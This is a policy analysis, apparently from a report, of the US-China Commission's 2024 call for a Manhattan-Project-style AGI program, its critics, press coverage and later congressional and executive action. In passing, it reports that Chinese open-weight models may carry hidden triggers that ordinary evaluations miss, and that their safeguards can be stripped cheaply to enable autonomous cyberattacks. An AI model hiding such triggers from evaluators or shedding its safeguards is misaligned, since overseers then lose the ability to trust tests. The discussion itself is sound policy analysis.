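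Power equipment has a similar problem. A data center needs large transformers, and an American factory with a DX order for them would have had to fill it before supplying a utility that was repairing its grid. The United States also imports many transformers, including about 450 large ones from China between 2006 and 2023 by a count in the same chapter, and the rules would not reach those foreign factories either. The commissioners also recommended restricting or banning Chinese transformers that can be serviced or monitored remotely, so they proposed to raise demand for transformers while cutting off part of the supply.

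The rating would affect builders most directly. A construction firm or a maker of cooling systems would have to put the program's sites ahead of hospitals and housing. But the Defense Production Act doesn't let the government direct individual workers through these orders, so the rating wouldn't fix a shortage of electricians. Electricity falls under separate Energy Department rules.

The commissioners' phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" also covers much more than a submarine program does. All DX orders rank equally, and a supplier who cannot meet them all goes by delivery date. If every server, cable and cooling pump for AI carried the rating, suppliers could no longer use it to tell which of those items mattered most, and AI orders would compete equally with submarine orders and displace most other weapons orders. The rating only sets the order in which existing factories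 supply their customers, so it would not add the factories that a program short of chips in 2024 needed.

### The hearing of 1 February 2024

The commissioners based the chapter partly on a February 2024 hearing, the first of six that year, which Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military, and he later became under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment in the Trump administration. Palantir might have gained from a program that paid AI companies, though there is no public evidence that the company's interests influenced Helberg.

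The USCC's hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels. The first panel dealt with Chinese equipment in American networks. The second was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", and its witnesses were Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security and two RAND Corporation researchers, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Edward Parker. Luong, then an analyst at a Georgetown University research center, spoke on the third, about commercial technology. She later wrote *Two Loops* for the Commission.

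None of the panels had AGI as its subject, and neither co-chair mentioned it when opening the session. Helberg came closest when he described AI as "a factory for intelligence: a system that can solve any puzzle". His main argument was that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could have four times the output and perhaps four times the military if it matched American productivity. "And so parity means the West is losing," he said, and he wanted technological dominance to be America's "north star".

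The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion gives policymakers no point at which they could stop. To keep the larger economy, the United States would have to stay more than four times as productive as China forever, and any rise in Chinese living standards would count as an American loss. The argument also applies to every technology that raises output, so it is not a reason to put AGI first.

Both co-chairs spoke at length about dangers, all of them from China. Helberg called TikTok a scourge on children and a vast intelligence operation. Wessel warned about Chinese batteries, Chinese equipment in critical infrastructure and dependence on Chinese drug makers. Neither raised the possibility that an American AI system might cause harm by accident or escape control.

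In the report, the commissioners cited these witnesses on AI only for narrower points. They used Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony that generative AI could make China's online influence campaigns cheaper, more convincing and harder to detect. They also cited Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology, who came nearest to asking for a national effort. She testified that Beijing had for years made combining AI with biology a national priority, and that Washington had yet to do so on the same scale.

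The AGI program itself seems to have come from the commissioners. Kuiken described to Axios the discussion "when I put this idea on the table", and in late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that Cliff Sims and Helberg had worked on it with him. Of the three, only Helberg was among the seven commissioners listed in the February transcript. By November there were twelve, including Kuiken and Sims, so the proposal probably took shape after the hearing, once the new members had joined. Sims had worked in the first Trump White House and Kuiken for the Senate's Democratic leader, so the proposal had sponsors from both parties.

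Others had already raised the idea. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays forecasting a government AGI project. Nobody has shown whether the commissioners took the idea from him. If they added the program at the drafting stage, it skipped the step where outside experts could have objected publicly.

### What chapter 3 offers in support

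The chapter compares the two countries on each of the main ingredients of AI. The table gives some of the figures the commissioners collected from outside studies.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Global cloud market share of the three largest companies | 67% | about 8% |
| Share of the world's large language models, September 2023 | 50% | 40% |
| Where the top 2% of AI researchers worked, 2022 (2019) | 57% (65%) | 12% (under 3%) |
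| Where the top 20% of AI researchers worked, 2022 (2019) | 42% (59%) | 28% (11%) |
| AI articles published | 359,415 | 575,258 |
| Citations of AI articles | 13.3 million | 8.8 million |
| Data expected in 2025, in zettabytes | 30.6 | 48.6 |

The commissioners found that the United States and like-minded countries had an advantage in advanced chips, and that the United States led in total computing power and in models. They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They reported that engineers thought Chinese models were a year or more behind, while Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said two years. They also noted that by June 2024 some analysts thought models from Baidu and Zhipu had matched GPT-4 on certain measures.

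A country that is ahead can still have good reason to hurry. The strongest support for urgency in these figures is the movement of researchers to China, whose share of the top fifth of researchers rose from 11 to 28 percent in three years. But the commissioners did not connect this shift to urgency, and long contracts and priority for equipment would do little to attract researchers.

To decide from the chapter whether a crash program was justified, a member of Congress would need to know roughly how far off AGI was, whether private companies would invest too little without the state, and whether a lead would last. The chapter's AI section does not discuss the first two questions. The commissioners addressed the third only with a general remark about first-mover advantages.

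The commissioners had more evidence on Chinese military AI. They cited a count of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, of which 119 appeared to concern AI directly. Of those 119, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 4 percent for command and control. The commissioners warned that the sample was old and partial. The contracts are good reason to worry about drones and sensors, but none of these categories requires AI that outperforms the best human minds at every task.

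The chapter discusses safety mainly as a subject of diplomacy. One box describes China's attendance at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month to hold talks on AI risk, and the resulting meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners called this "surface-level engagement" because China would not commit to limits on military AI. Elsewhere they noted that experts in both countries feared AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty military decisions.

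The commission also said China could be held back by its rules requiring companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to check whether a model gives "safe" answers. "Safe" here largely means politically acceptable to the Communist Party, so the criticism is fair. Still, this is the fullest account of testing before release in the chapter's AI section, and a legislator who first read about testing there would learn to see it as a handicap.

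### Manhattan or Apollo

The program's name implied a good deal that the commissioners did not write down. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, built secret towns for it, censored mail and owned the plants, though companies such as DuPont did much of the building and operating under contract. Within days of taking charge in September 1942, General Leslie Groves obtained the top wartime priority rating, the equivalent of today's DX rating. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would have the bomb first.

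By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the monopoly the United States had held since its first test four years earlier. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as proof of a first-mover advantage has to account for how short that monopoly was.

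The most misleading part of the comparison may be that the Manhattan Project produced a weapon. A bomb does nothing until its owner decides to drop it, whereas much of the AGI safety debate is about whether the owner could reliably direct the system at all.

The Apollo program also had a rival, but a civilian agency ran it in public, failures included, toward a known deadline, and the Soviet Union lost only prestige by coming second. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 21 months while engineers reworked the spacecraft, and it still reached the moon in 1969. So a state can stop for safety during a race and still win, at least when it has a comfortable lead or its rival has troubles of its own. An AGI program on this model would probably publish more and frighten other countries less, but its methods would be easier to copy.

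Kuiken didn't think the name mattered much. He told Axios that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were both "contracts with industry to accomplish the objective". His reading fits the text of the recommendation, which covers contracts and priority ratings and doesn't mention secrecy or government ownership. But most readers never saw the text. The Washington Times (2024) said the commissioners had modeled their proposal on the "secret World War II-era crash project" that built the first nuclear bomb, which fairly describes what the name calls to mind. The Trump administration later compared an AI program of its own to the Manhattan Project.

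### How the press told it

When Cleveland (2024) presented the report in *Opening Statement of Chairman Robin Cleveland*, she warned about parcels from China that might hold toxic toys or fentanyl before she turned to China's "accelerating efforts" in chips, AI and quantum computing. Fox News also put the parcels before AGI, and emphasized that the Commission had for the first time urged Congress to end China's favored trade status.

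MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, led its story with AGI. It reported that the commissioners had stressed the risk of falling behind China in AGI and that Chinese investment raised concerns about AGI tilting the global balance of power. The commissioners had made that point about AI in general, so the story made the recommendation seem to rest on more evidence than it had.

Helberg went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". The Commission's best-known critic mainly attacked that statement.

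### Garrison Lovely's objections

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded on the day of the release with an article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which accused the commissioners of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". He relied on four claims, some better supported than others.

The most important criticism is that the report contains no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in the recommendation itself. The AI section of chapter 3 supports his criticism. The evidence it gives of Chinese plans is the 2017 national AI plan, the "AI+" initiative, subsidies for chips, a state data agency and military purchases. Lovely added that the 2017 plan's target for China's AI industry, one trillion yuan by 2030, looks like ordinary industrial policy because it is only a little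 above what market forecasters now expect.

He argued that any solid evidence that China was racing belonged in the report, but he did not claim that China wasn't racing. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of China's intentions in 2024, since it predates modern chatbots. The commissioners receive classified briefings, so some of them may have known things they could not publish. If so, the public still could not check the claim, which Helberg had made to a news agency.

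In an appendix, Lovely reprinted a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarizing what the physicist Steve Hsu had reported after meeting officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu said China had no AGI crash program because nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear backing from the top. He said the Chinese expected to copy whatever the Americans achieved and sell it more cheaply. This is second-hand, but Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so the report departed from his usual message. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two once it had won, which begins an argument that such a race defeats itself.

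About a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model, Kuiken told Axios that Washington should not wait for evidence. He had told the other commissioners that Chinese progress could catch them off guard at any moment and that they should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

DeepSeek supported his case. It showed that a Chinese laboratory could come closer to the frontier than the lag of one to two years in chapter 3 suggested, and the company had openly made AGI its goal. But a private company with that ambition is different from a state program. Kuiken's argument for precaution could also be applied to any feared technology, whatever the evidence, and the commissioners used the same reasoning a year later when they presumed a hidden Chinese quantum project. The argument is a good reason to find out more about Chinese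 AI, but justifying a crash program would also require some estimate of what it would cost and what it might provoke.

### The definition, and two versions of one verb

Lovely's second claim is that the commissioners' definition of AGI contradicts itself. He asked whether AGI is "as good" as people or surpasses the smartest of them. The two halves of the definition don't strictly conflict, because a system that beats the best human mind at every task is also better than people in every domain. But this makes the first half redundant, and the second half describes what most people call superintelligence. The commissioners were wrong to write that AGI is "generally defined" this way. OpenAI, for instance, uses a less demanding definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

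Because of this confusion, officials running a program with a fixed goal might declare success under the lower standard and cut its funding years before meeting the higher one. A rival that met the lower standard first might already have most of the economic and military gains that worried the commissioners.

Accounts differ on whether AGI, in the Commission's definition, would "surpass" or "usurp" the sharpest human minds. Lovely quoted "surpass" on the day of the release, as did Fox News the same week. MeriTalk quoted "usurp", as did The Washington Times on 26 November. The Commission's printed files, including the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), have "surpass", but its web list of recommendations still had "usurp" in February 2026.

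Most likely, the staff made the web list from a different draft and nobody noticed. A correction seems less likely because both words were in circulation within a week, the web version kept "usurp" for more than a year, and the download page for the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) has no notice of a change. "Usurp" means to seize a place without any right to it, so the web version describes, presumably by accident, the outcome that people worried about loss of control fear most.

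### Errors about AI

Lovely's third claim concerns technical mistakes, and the ones he quoted are in the chapter. The commissioners referred to "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3", but no such model existed. ChatGPT is a product that launched with a model called GPT-3.5. They wrote that "OpenAI, a closed model, cut off China's access", although OpenAI is a company. They also wrote that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which has no clear meaning.

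The chapter contains other errors. It lists 33, 28 and 22 groups of data centers outside China for Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83. Lovely also made an error when he wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, since chapter 3 alone has 626.

A wrong product name doesn't make a policy wrong, but the errors about AI cluster in the pages on language models, and the AGI program depended on a judgment about where those models were heading. The pages on chips are much better. The commissioners checked Huawei's performance claims against an independent analysis and explained why low factory yields raise its costs. The staff evidently knew a lot about semiconductors, or knew whom to ask. They were weakest on language models, and no one with the knowledge to catch "ChatGPT-3" seems to have read the final text.

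### The missile gap

Lovely's last claim is that the "missile gap" story was beginning again. In the late 1950s, defense officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large buildup. Better intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four such missiles while the United States had dozens. Lovely noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had warned of a "compute gap" the week before.

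The missile gap comparison fits Lehane better than it fits the commissioners. The missile gap was a false claim that the United States was behind, whereas chapter 3 describes the country as ahead in compute and most other areas. The commissioners lacked evidence that China was sprinting toward one particular goal. Both mistakes can lead to the same overreaction, but a legislator would need different information to catch each one. Aerial and satellite photographs helped settle the argument about missiles. They can also reveal a data center, but not what its owner is training there.

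American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In September 1949, weeks after the Soviets had exploded their first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 the most likely year for one. That case supports Kuiken's advice to expect surprises, just as the missile gap supports Lovely's warning, but neither precedent shows whether Washington was more likely to overestimate or underestimate Chinese AI in 2024.

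### Whether the money was needed, and who would be in control

When Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commissioners had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI, the host, Jordan Schneider, replied that no government action had been necessary, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you". The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money. The four American technology giants whose spending Luong counted put more than ten times that adjusted figure into AI infrastructure in 2025. The commissioners were right that AGI would become a central aim of the industry, but Schneider's point undermines their case for public money. If companies will race without a subsidy, the state can help most with what they have less reason to pay for, such as security against foreign spies and tests whose results might delay a release.

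Axios asked the commissioners how they had taken into account some people's concern that AGI is dangerous because humans could lose control of it. Kuiken answered that most people would want AGI in American hands, and that he would choose American democracy over China's government "any day of the week". He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them.

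Many who fear loss of control would agree with Kuiken about democracy, but they worry that neither government would be in charge. If that could happen, building AGI first would not protect anyone, and a hurried program may make losing control more likely. Kuiken's answer covers only the case in which AGI works as intended and the question is whose orders it follows.

When asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he thought the administration wanted to unleash the companies but was not "completely allergic to regulations in a field like this as things unfold". The lack of rules did not worry him at that point. He would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". He treated safety as a mild constraint, since he thought rules could come later and delay was the greater danger.

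Yet the program would have given the government an unusual chance to set conditions. A company that wants a long federal contract and priority access to scarce equipment has reason to accept terms such as outside testing before each larger model or strict protection of its weights. Congress could have written those terms into the contracts without passing any general regulation of AI, and companies that disliked them could have declined the money. The commissioners could have proposed this without changing anything they said about China.

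## What Congress and the executive did with the advice

Congress has not created the AGI program or appropriated money for it, and no member appears to have introduced a bill for it in the form the commissioners described. The advice may still have had other effects.

Statutes and executive orders seldom cite the reports that inspired them, so a missing citation is little evidence that a report had no influence. Dates are more useful, because if a bill or order contained an idea before the Commission recommended it, the Commission may have added support but cannot have been the source.

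### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program in the Energy Department. The order describes the program as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and places the United States in a race for global technology dominance in AI. Both ideas had appeared in the Commission's 2024 report.

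The program itself is quite different. The department must combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and a set of AI models into one platform, on which AI agents would propose hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI or the Commission, and it does not assign any DX ratings.

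The Genesis Mission, a large science program that invokes the Manhattan Project, also brought no new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. In July 2025 Congress had already given the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to start work on self-improving models for science. That is about half a percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

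The name "Manhattan Project" had also been in use for some time. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI *safety*, a government effort to learn how to control advanced systems. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The Energy Department had its own reason to like the comparison, since it inherited the laboratories that built the bomb. The Commission may have helped make the phrase respectable in both parties, but the administration could easily have arrived at it on its own.

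Congress came closest to addressing AGI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act orders the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what China and other rivals are doing, and work out how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's. It must also consider technical guardrails and how people could override such a system. Its report is due at the end of January 2027.

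The commissioners had asked Congress to acquire AGI. Congress instead asked the Pentagon to consider it, and gave it a list of safety questions, which the commissioners' recommendation had not included. The act doesn't cite the Commission, and legislators had other reasons to ask about AGI, since DeepSeek and several American companies had by then named it as their goal.

The House Select Committee on China came closer to the commissioners' reasoning earlier, in April 2025, when it published an investigation of DeepSeek and urged the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. Kuiken had been making much the same argument that winter. But the committee could have taken the phrase from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has for decades described its purpose as preventing strategic surprise.

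### Tracking chips and putting American buyers first

The Commission's 2025 proposal to track advanced chips came after members of Congress and the White House had taken up the idea. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House the same month. The legislation would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips and require sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, also recommended exploring location checks.

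The Commission wanted a "policy of denial" for exports to China, but the executive loosened licensing instead. Three weeks after the Commission's report, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about that level. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes American policy as at a crossroads between a "transactional approach" to China and robust enforcement. The Commission has consistently argued for enforcement, while the President favored the transactional approach for much of the year.

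The January rule required an exporter to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough of the product and that making chips for China would not divert factory capacity from American customers. The commissioners recommended a similar certificate ten months later. Their proposal would add high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging and would write the requirement into law, which is much harder to undo than an agency rule.

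The idea was also older than the January rule. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies selling advanced chips to China to certify that American buyers came first. House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final text in December. The 2026 recommendation therefore revives a Senate proposal that Congress as a whole had declined. It helps the proposal's supporters, who can now cite a commission with members from both parties.

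### The rent proposal and the remote-access rule

In 2025 the commissioners wanted to let customers in China rent powerful chips through the cloud, under supervision. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 instead closed what Stan calls a loophole, the remote use of Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia.

The Commission's public advice probably had little influence on the rule. The House had already passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls in September 2024, and it passed another by a wide margin in January 2026. The rule also came out during a scandal at Nvidia, just after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Chinese competitors and the Chinese military at $10 billion. This pressure would have given the department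 a reason to show that it was closing a gap.

Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commissioners talk regularly with executive officials, including the under secretary of commerce whose bureau writes such rules. Those officials could have heard the commissioners' evidence on Malaysia privately, before anyone else did. In their report, published two days after the rule, the commissioners described remote use as a way for Chinese firms to narrow their shortfall in compute. That view fits the department's reasoning better than it fits the commissioners' own proposal of the year before.

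The two policies are more alike in practice than they look. Both require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, whether to refuse Chinese AI developers or to serve them only under license, and a shell company in Singapore can evade either in the same way. They differ in how they affect honest customers. Under the rent model, a Chinese hospital chain could buy computing time openly, and the American government would learn something about demand in China. A ban gives up that information and pushes such customers toward Huawei's chips. It also denies a leading Chinese laboratory the compute it could have rented, and anyone who thinks the contest depends on training the strongest model will consider that worth the losses.

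### One agency for export controls

The proposal at the top of the 2025 list, a single agency for export controls and sanctions, has the longest history. In 2010 Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defense secretary, proposed a single control list, a single licensing agency and a single agency to coordinate enforcement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the idea raised under Obama led to no institutional changes.

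The Commission reached this proposal in stages, asking for more each time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Tariffs, Export Control Reform Among Recommendations in China Report*, the Commission asked in an earlier annual report only for an evaluation of whether one licensing system could cover both the Commerce Department's list of sensitive civilian goods and the list of munitions. In 2024, according to the USCC list of recommendations, it asked for a senior official to coordinate export control initiatives and a joint task force under the national security advisor, with its own budget and staff. The next year it asked for a merged agency.

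No such agency exists, and Commerce was still issuing the remote-access rule through its own bureau in November 2026. A merger would take offices from four departments and powers from the congressional committees that oversee them. The commissioners knew this, and in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025), they wrote that the Commission "defers to congressional committees" on where to put the new authority. That was tactful, but it left the hardest question to committees that would lose powers in a merger.

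### Two reports on Chinese models

The best chance to compare the Commission with legislators on one subject came in November 2026, when both published on Chinese open-weight models. The Commission published its proposal on 18 November. On 20 November two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report with 12 recommendations. The table compares the two, using Radio Free Asia's summary of the Commission's proposals and the account of the House report in Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

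| Point | Commission, 18 November | House chairmen, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Data and cybersecurity risks | The same, plus dependence on China and copying of American models |
| Most sensitive uses | Allowed for a limited time after an independent assessment | Barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions |
| Testing | A condition of each authorization | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models |
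| Origin of models | Fuller disclosure | A sourcing standard and an AI bill of materials |
| American alternative | None reported | A national open-weight initiative |
| Copying of American models | None reported | Penalties for it |

The two agree most on identifying where AI models come from. An AI bill of materials lists the models and other components inside a product. The other measures depend on it, because a utility cannot stop using a Chinese model it doesn't know it has. In the foreword to their report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen write that replacing the renamed derivatives of a Chinese model can take months.

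The Commission and the chairmen disagree about what a test can prove. The Commission would let a power company use a Chinese model if an independent assessor cleared it. The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of sensitive functions altogether. One of their findings is that the behavior and security of these models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, a certificate could falsely reassure an operator whose model has a hidden trigger that the assessor missed. The Commission's approach works better in the many cases where the likely fault is one that assessors can find, such as insecure code, and where a ban would leave a small water utility paying far more for an American model that might have the same faults.

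Neither approach addresses one of the dangers that the chairmen describe at greatest length. They report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which its American developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. They also cite breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Barring an American hospital from running Zhipu's model would not stop a criminal from running it. The part of the House report that helps with this danger is its recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses.

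The chairmen measure the danger of a Chinese model by how close it comes to Mythos Preview, an American model. In doing so, they also implicitly concede that the danger lies partly in what the model can do and not only in who made it.

The two reports came out two days apart, so neither can have copied the other's published text. The House committees had announced their inquiry on 29 April, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). By 31 July, according to the same committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), they were already examining where the models came from, whether their developers had copied American systems, and whether the United States had an adequate open-weight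 strategy. Three of the report's later groups of recommendations deal with those same subjects.

Luong's commission staff paper on Chinese open models came out five weeks before the inquiry, and committee staff may well have read it. But Moolenaar's committee had been working on the subject since its DeepSeek report a year before. That report suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. In June 2025 Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, turned this suggestion into the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, it would require agencies to get approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use a model from a company such as DeepSeek. The defense act of December 2025 then required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from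 its systems.

So Congress had already enacted a stricter rule for one department by the time the Commission proposed its assessments. The House chairmen's plan for an American alternative also had a precedent. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The expiring authorization is the part of the Commission's proposal most likely to be new. If a 2027 bill includes it, that will be better evidence of the Commission's influence than anything in the record so far.

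### How often Congress takes the advice

The Commission does not regularly publish the share of its recommendations that are adopted, which would show how typical these cases are. Trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that Congress often does not act on the recommendations, but this is their professional impression rather than a count.

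The GAO checks its recommendations four years after making them and usually finds that agencies have carried out between 70 and 80 percent. That rate would be a poor benchmark for the Commission, which asks Congress to pass laws. Most GAO recommendations ask one agency to fix one procedure, which the agency can do without a vote in Congress.

The table below grades eight of the Commission's ideas that relate to AI. It is a small selection, and another reader might grade some of them differently.

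| Idea and year | Earlier form | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI program, 2024 | Essays and a draft order, mid-2024 | Echoed in the Genesis Mission |
| Office to restrict investment in Chinese technology, 2024 | Executive order, August 2023 | Enacted in part, December 2025 |
| Tracking of advanced chips, 2025 | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Introduced as a bill before the report |
| "Policy of denial" for exports, 2025 | Presumption of denial, 2022 | Executive loosened the rule, January 2026 |
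| Supervised renting of chips, 2025 | Proposed customer checks for cloud companies, January 2024 | Executive restricted remote access, November 2026 |
| Single agency for controls and sanctions, 2025 | Obama administration, 2010 | No agency |
| Certificate on crowding out, 2026 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Too recent |
| Assessment of Chinese models, 2026 | Ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon, 2025 | Too recent |

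Of the six ideas that have had a year or more to be adopted, Congress has enacted one, and only in part. That idea, a limit on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, went into the same defense act as the steering committee. The provision mostly gave a firmer legal basis to a program that the Treasury Department already ran. The total would be three on a generous count that included the tracking bill and the Genesis Mission, and zero if an idea had to begin with the Commission to count.

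The Commission has had more success outside AI. Its second key recommendation of 2024, after the AGI program, was to end the exemption that let parcels worth less than $800 into the country without duty. Trump ended it for Chinese goods in May 2025, and in July Congress voted to repeal it for every country from 2027. Members of Congress had been trying to do this for years, the change took a few lines of law, and it raised revenue. The BIOSECURE Act, for which Kuiken gave the Commission credit, also became law in December 2025. The AGI program, by contrast, needed new money and a new organization, and it had no earlier bill with sponsors eager to pass it.

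Two years may also be too short a period to judge whether advice has worked. The House chairmen recall that the House intelligence committee warned about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace their equipment. Counting the committee's adopted recommendations in 2014 would have made it look ineffective.

### Race language in Congress

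If the commissioners mainly changed how legislators talk, a study of hearing transcripts could show it. Researchers could count how often members describe AI as a race before and after November 2024, and compare members who cite the Commission with their colleagues. Little work of this kind has been published on Congress. In the nearest well-known study, which covers the press, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched English-language articles on AI from 2012 to 2019 for phrases that describe it as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all writing about AI peaked in 2015. Race framing was therefore well established before the Commission wrote its first chapter on AI.

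The examples from Congress suggest the same. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports that Moolenaar opened the June 2025 hearing on Chinese AI by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI as its central technology, and that leadership in AI might determine the future balance of power. The Commission's 2024 chapter also opens with the balance of power. But people in Washington have talked about technology this way since Sputnik, and Moolenaar chairs a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so he could have framed AI this way without drawing on the Commission.

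The foreword to the House report of November 2026 describes America as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing closes the gap with "stolen intelligence". In 2024 the commissioners had to argue that the United States should race, but two years later the chairmen took the race for granted and accused Beijing of cheating.

Policies framed around a race can also support safety. The administration's *Winning the Race* called for research on how to understand and control advanced models, on the grounds that officials find it hard to use a system in defense, or anywhere lives are at stake, if they cannot predict what it will do. This treats safety as a competitive advantage, since a country that can trust its systems can use them in these settings.

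### The frontier AI bills

By December 2026 some members of Congress were working on bills that go well beyond anything the Commission has recommended. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law.

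Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

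None of these measures comes from the Commission's public AI recommendations, which since 2024 have not proposed a test for any American model. The last contradicts the Commission's 2024 advice to give AI orders priority over nearly everything else in the economy. All three bills would let the government block a model, so their sponsors accept that safety can be a constraint and are willing to impose it anyway, without needing to show that tested models sell better.

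Others have argued for action on grounds closer to the Commission's. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress, not the states, to take control of a technology that they consider central to national security and foreign relations. Congress created the Commission on the same grounds, which Arnold and Amdur use to support rules for American companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI had asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. The commissioners could have recommended the same measures to guard against accidents that would give China the lead.

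The argument that safety is an asset is strongest for open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the world's supply of them to China. The House chairmen also want an American alternative, but they say companies choose Chinese models for cost, customization and performance, not safety. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower initial cost.

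If Montgomery is right, being safer will not win customers for an American model. Congress could change that by barring utilities from running any untested model, whoever made it. Developers that had paid for testing would then have an advantage over cheaper rivals that had not. The Commission's expiring authorization would impose this requirement only on Chinese models. If it covered every model, the companies that benefited would quite possibly include some Chinese ones.

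## How commissions with other mandates described AI

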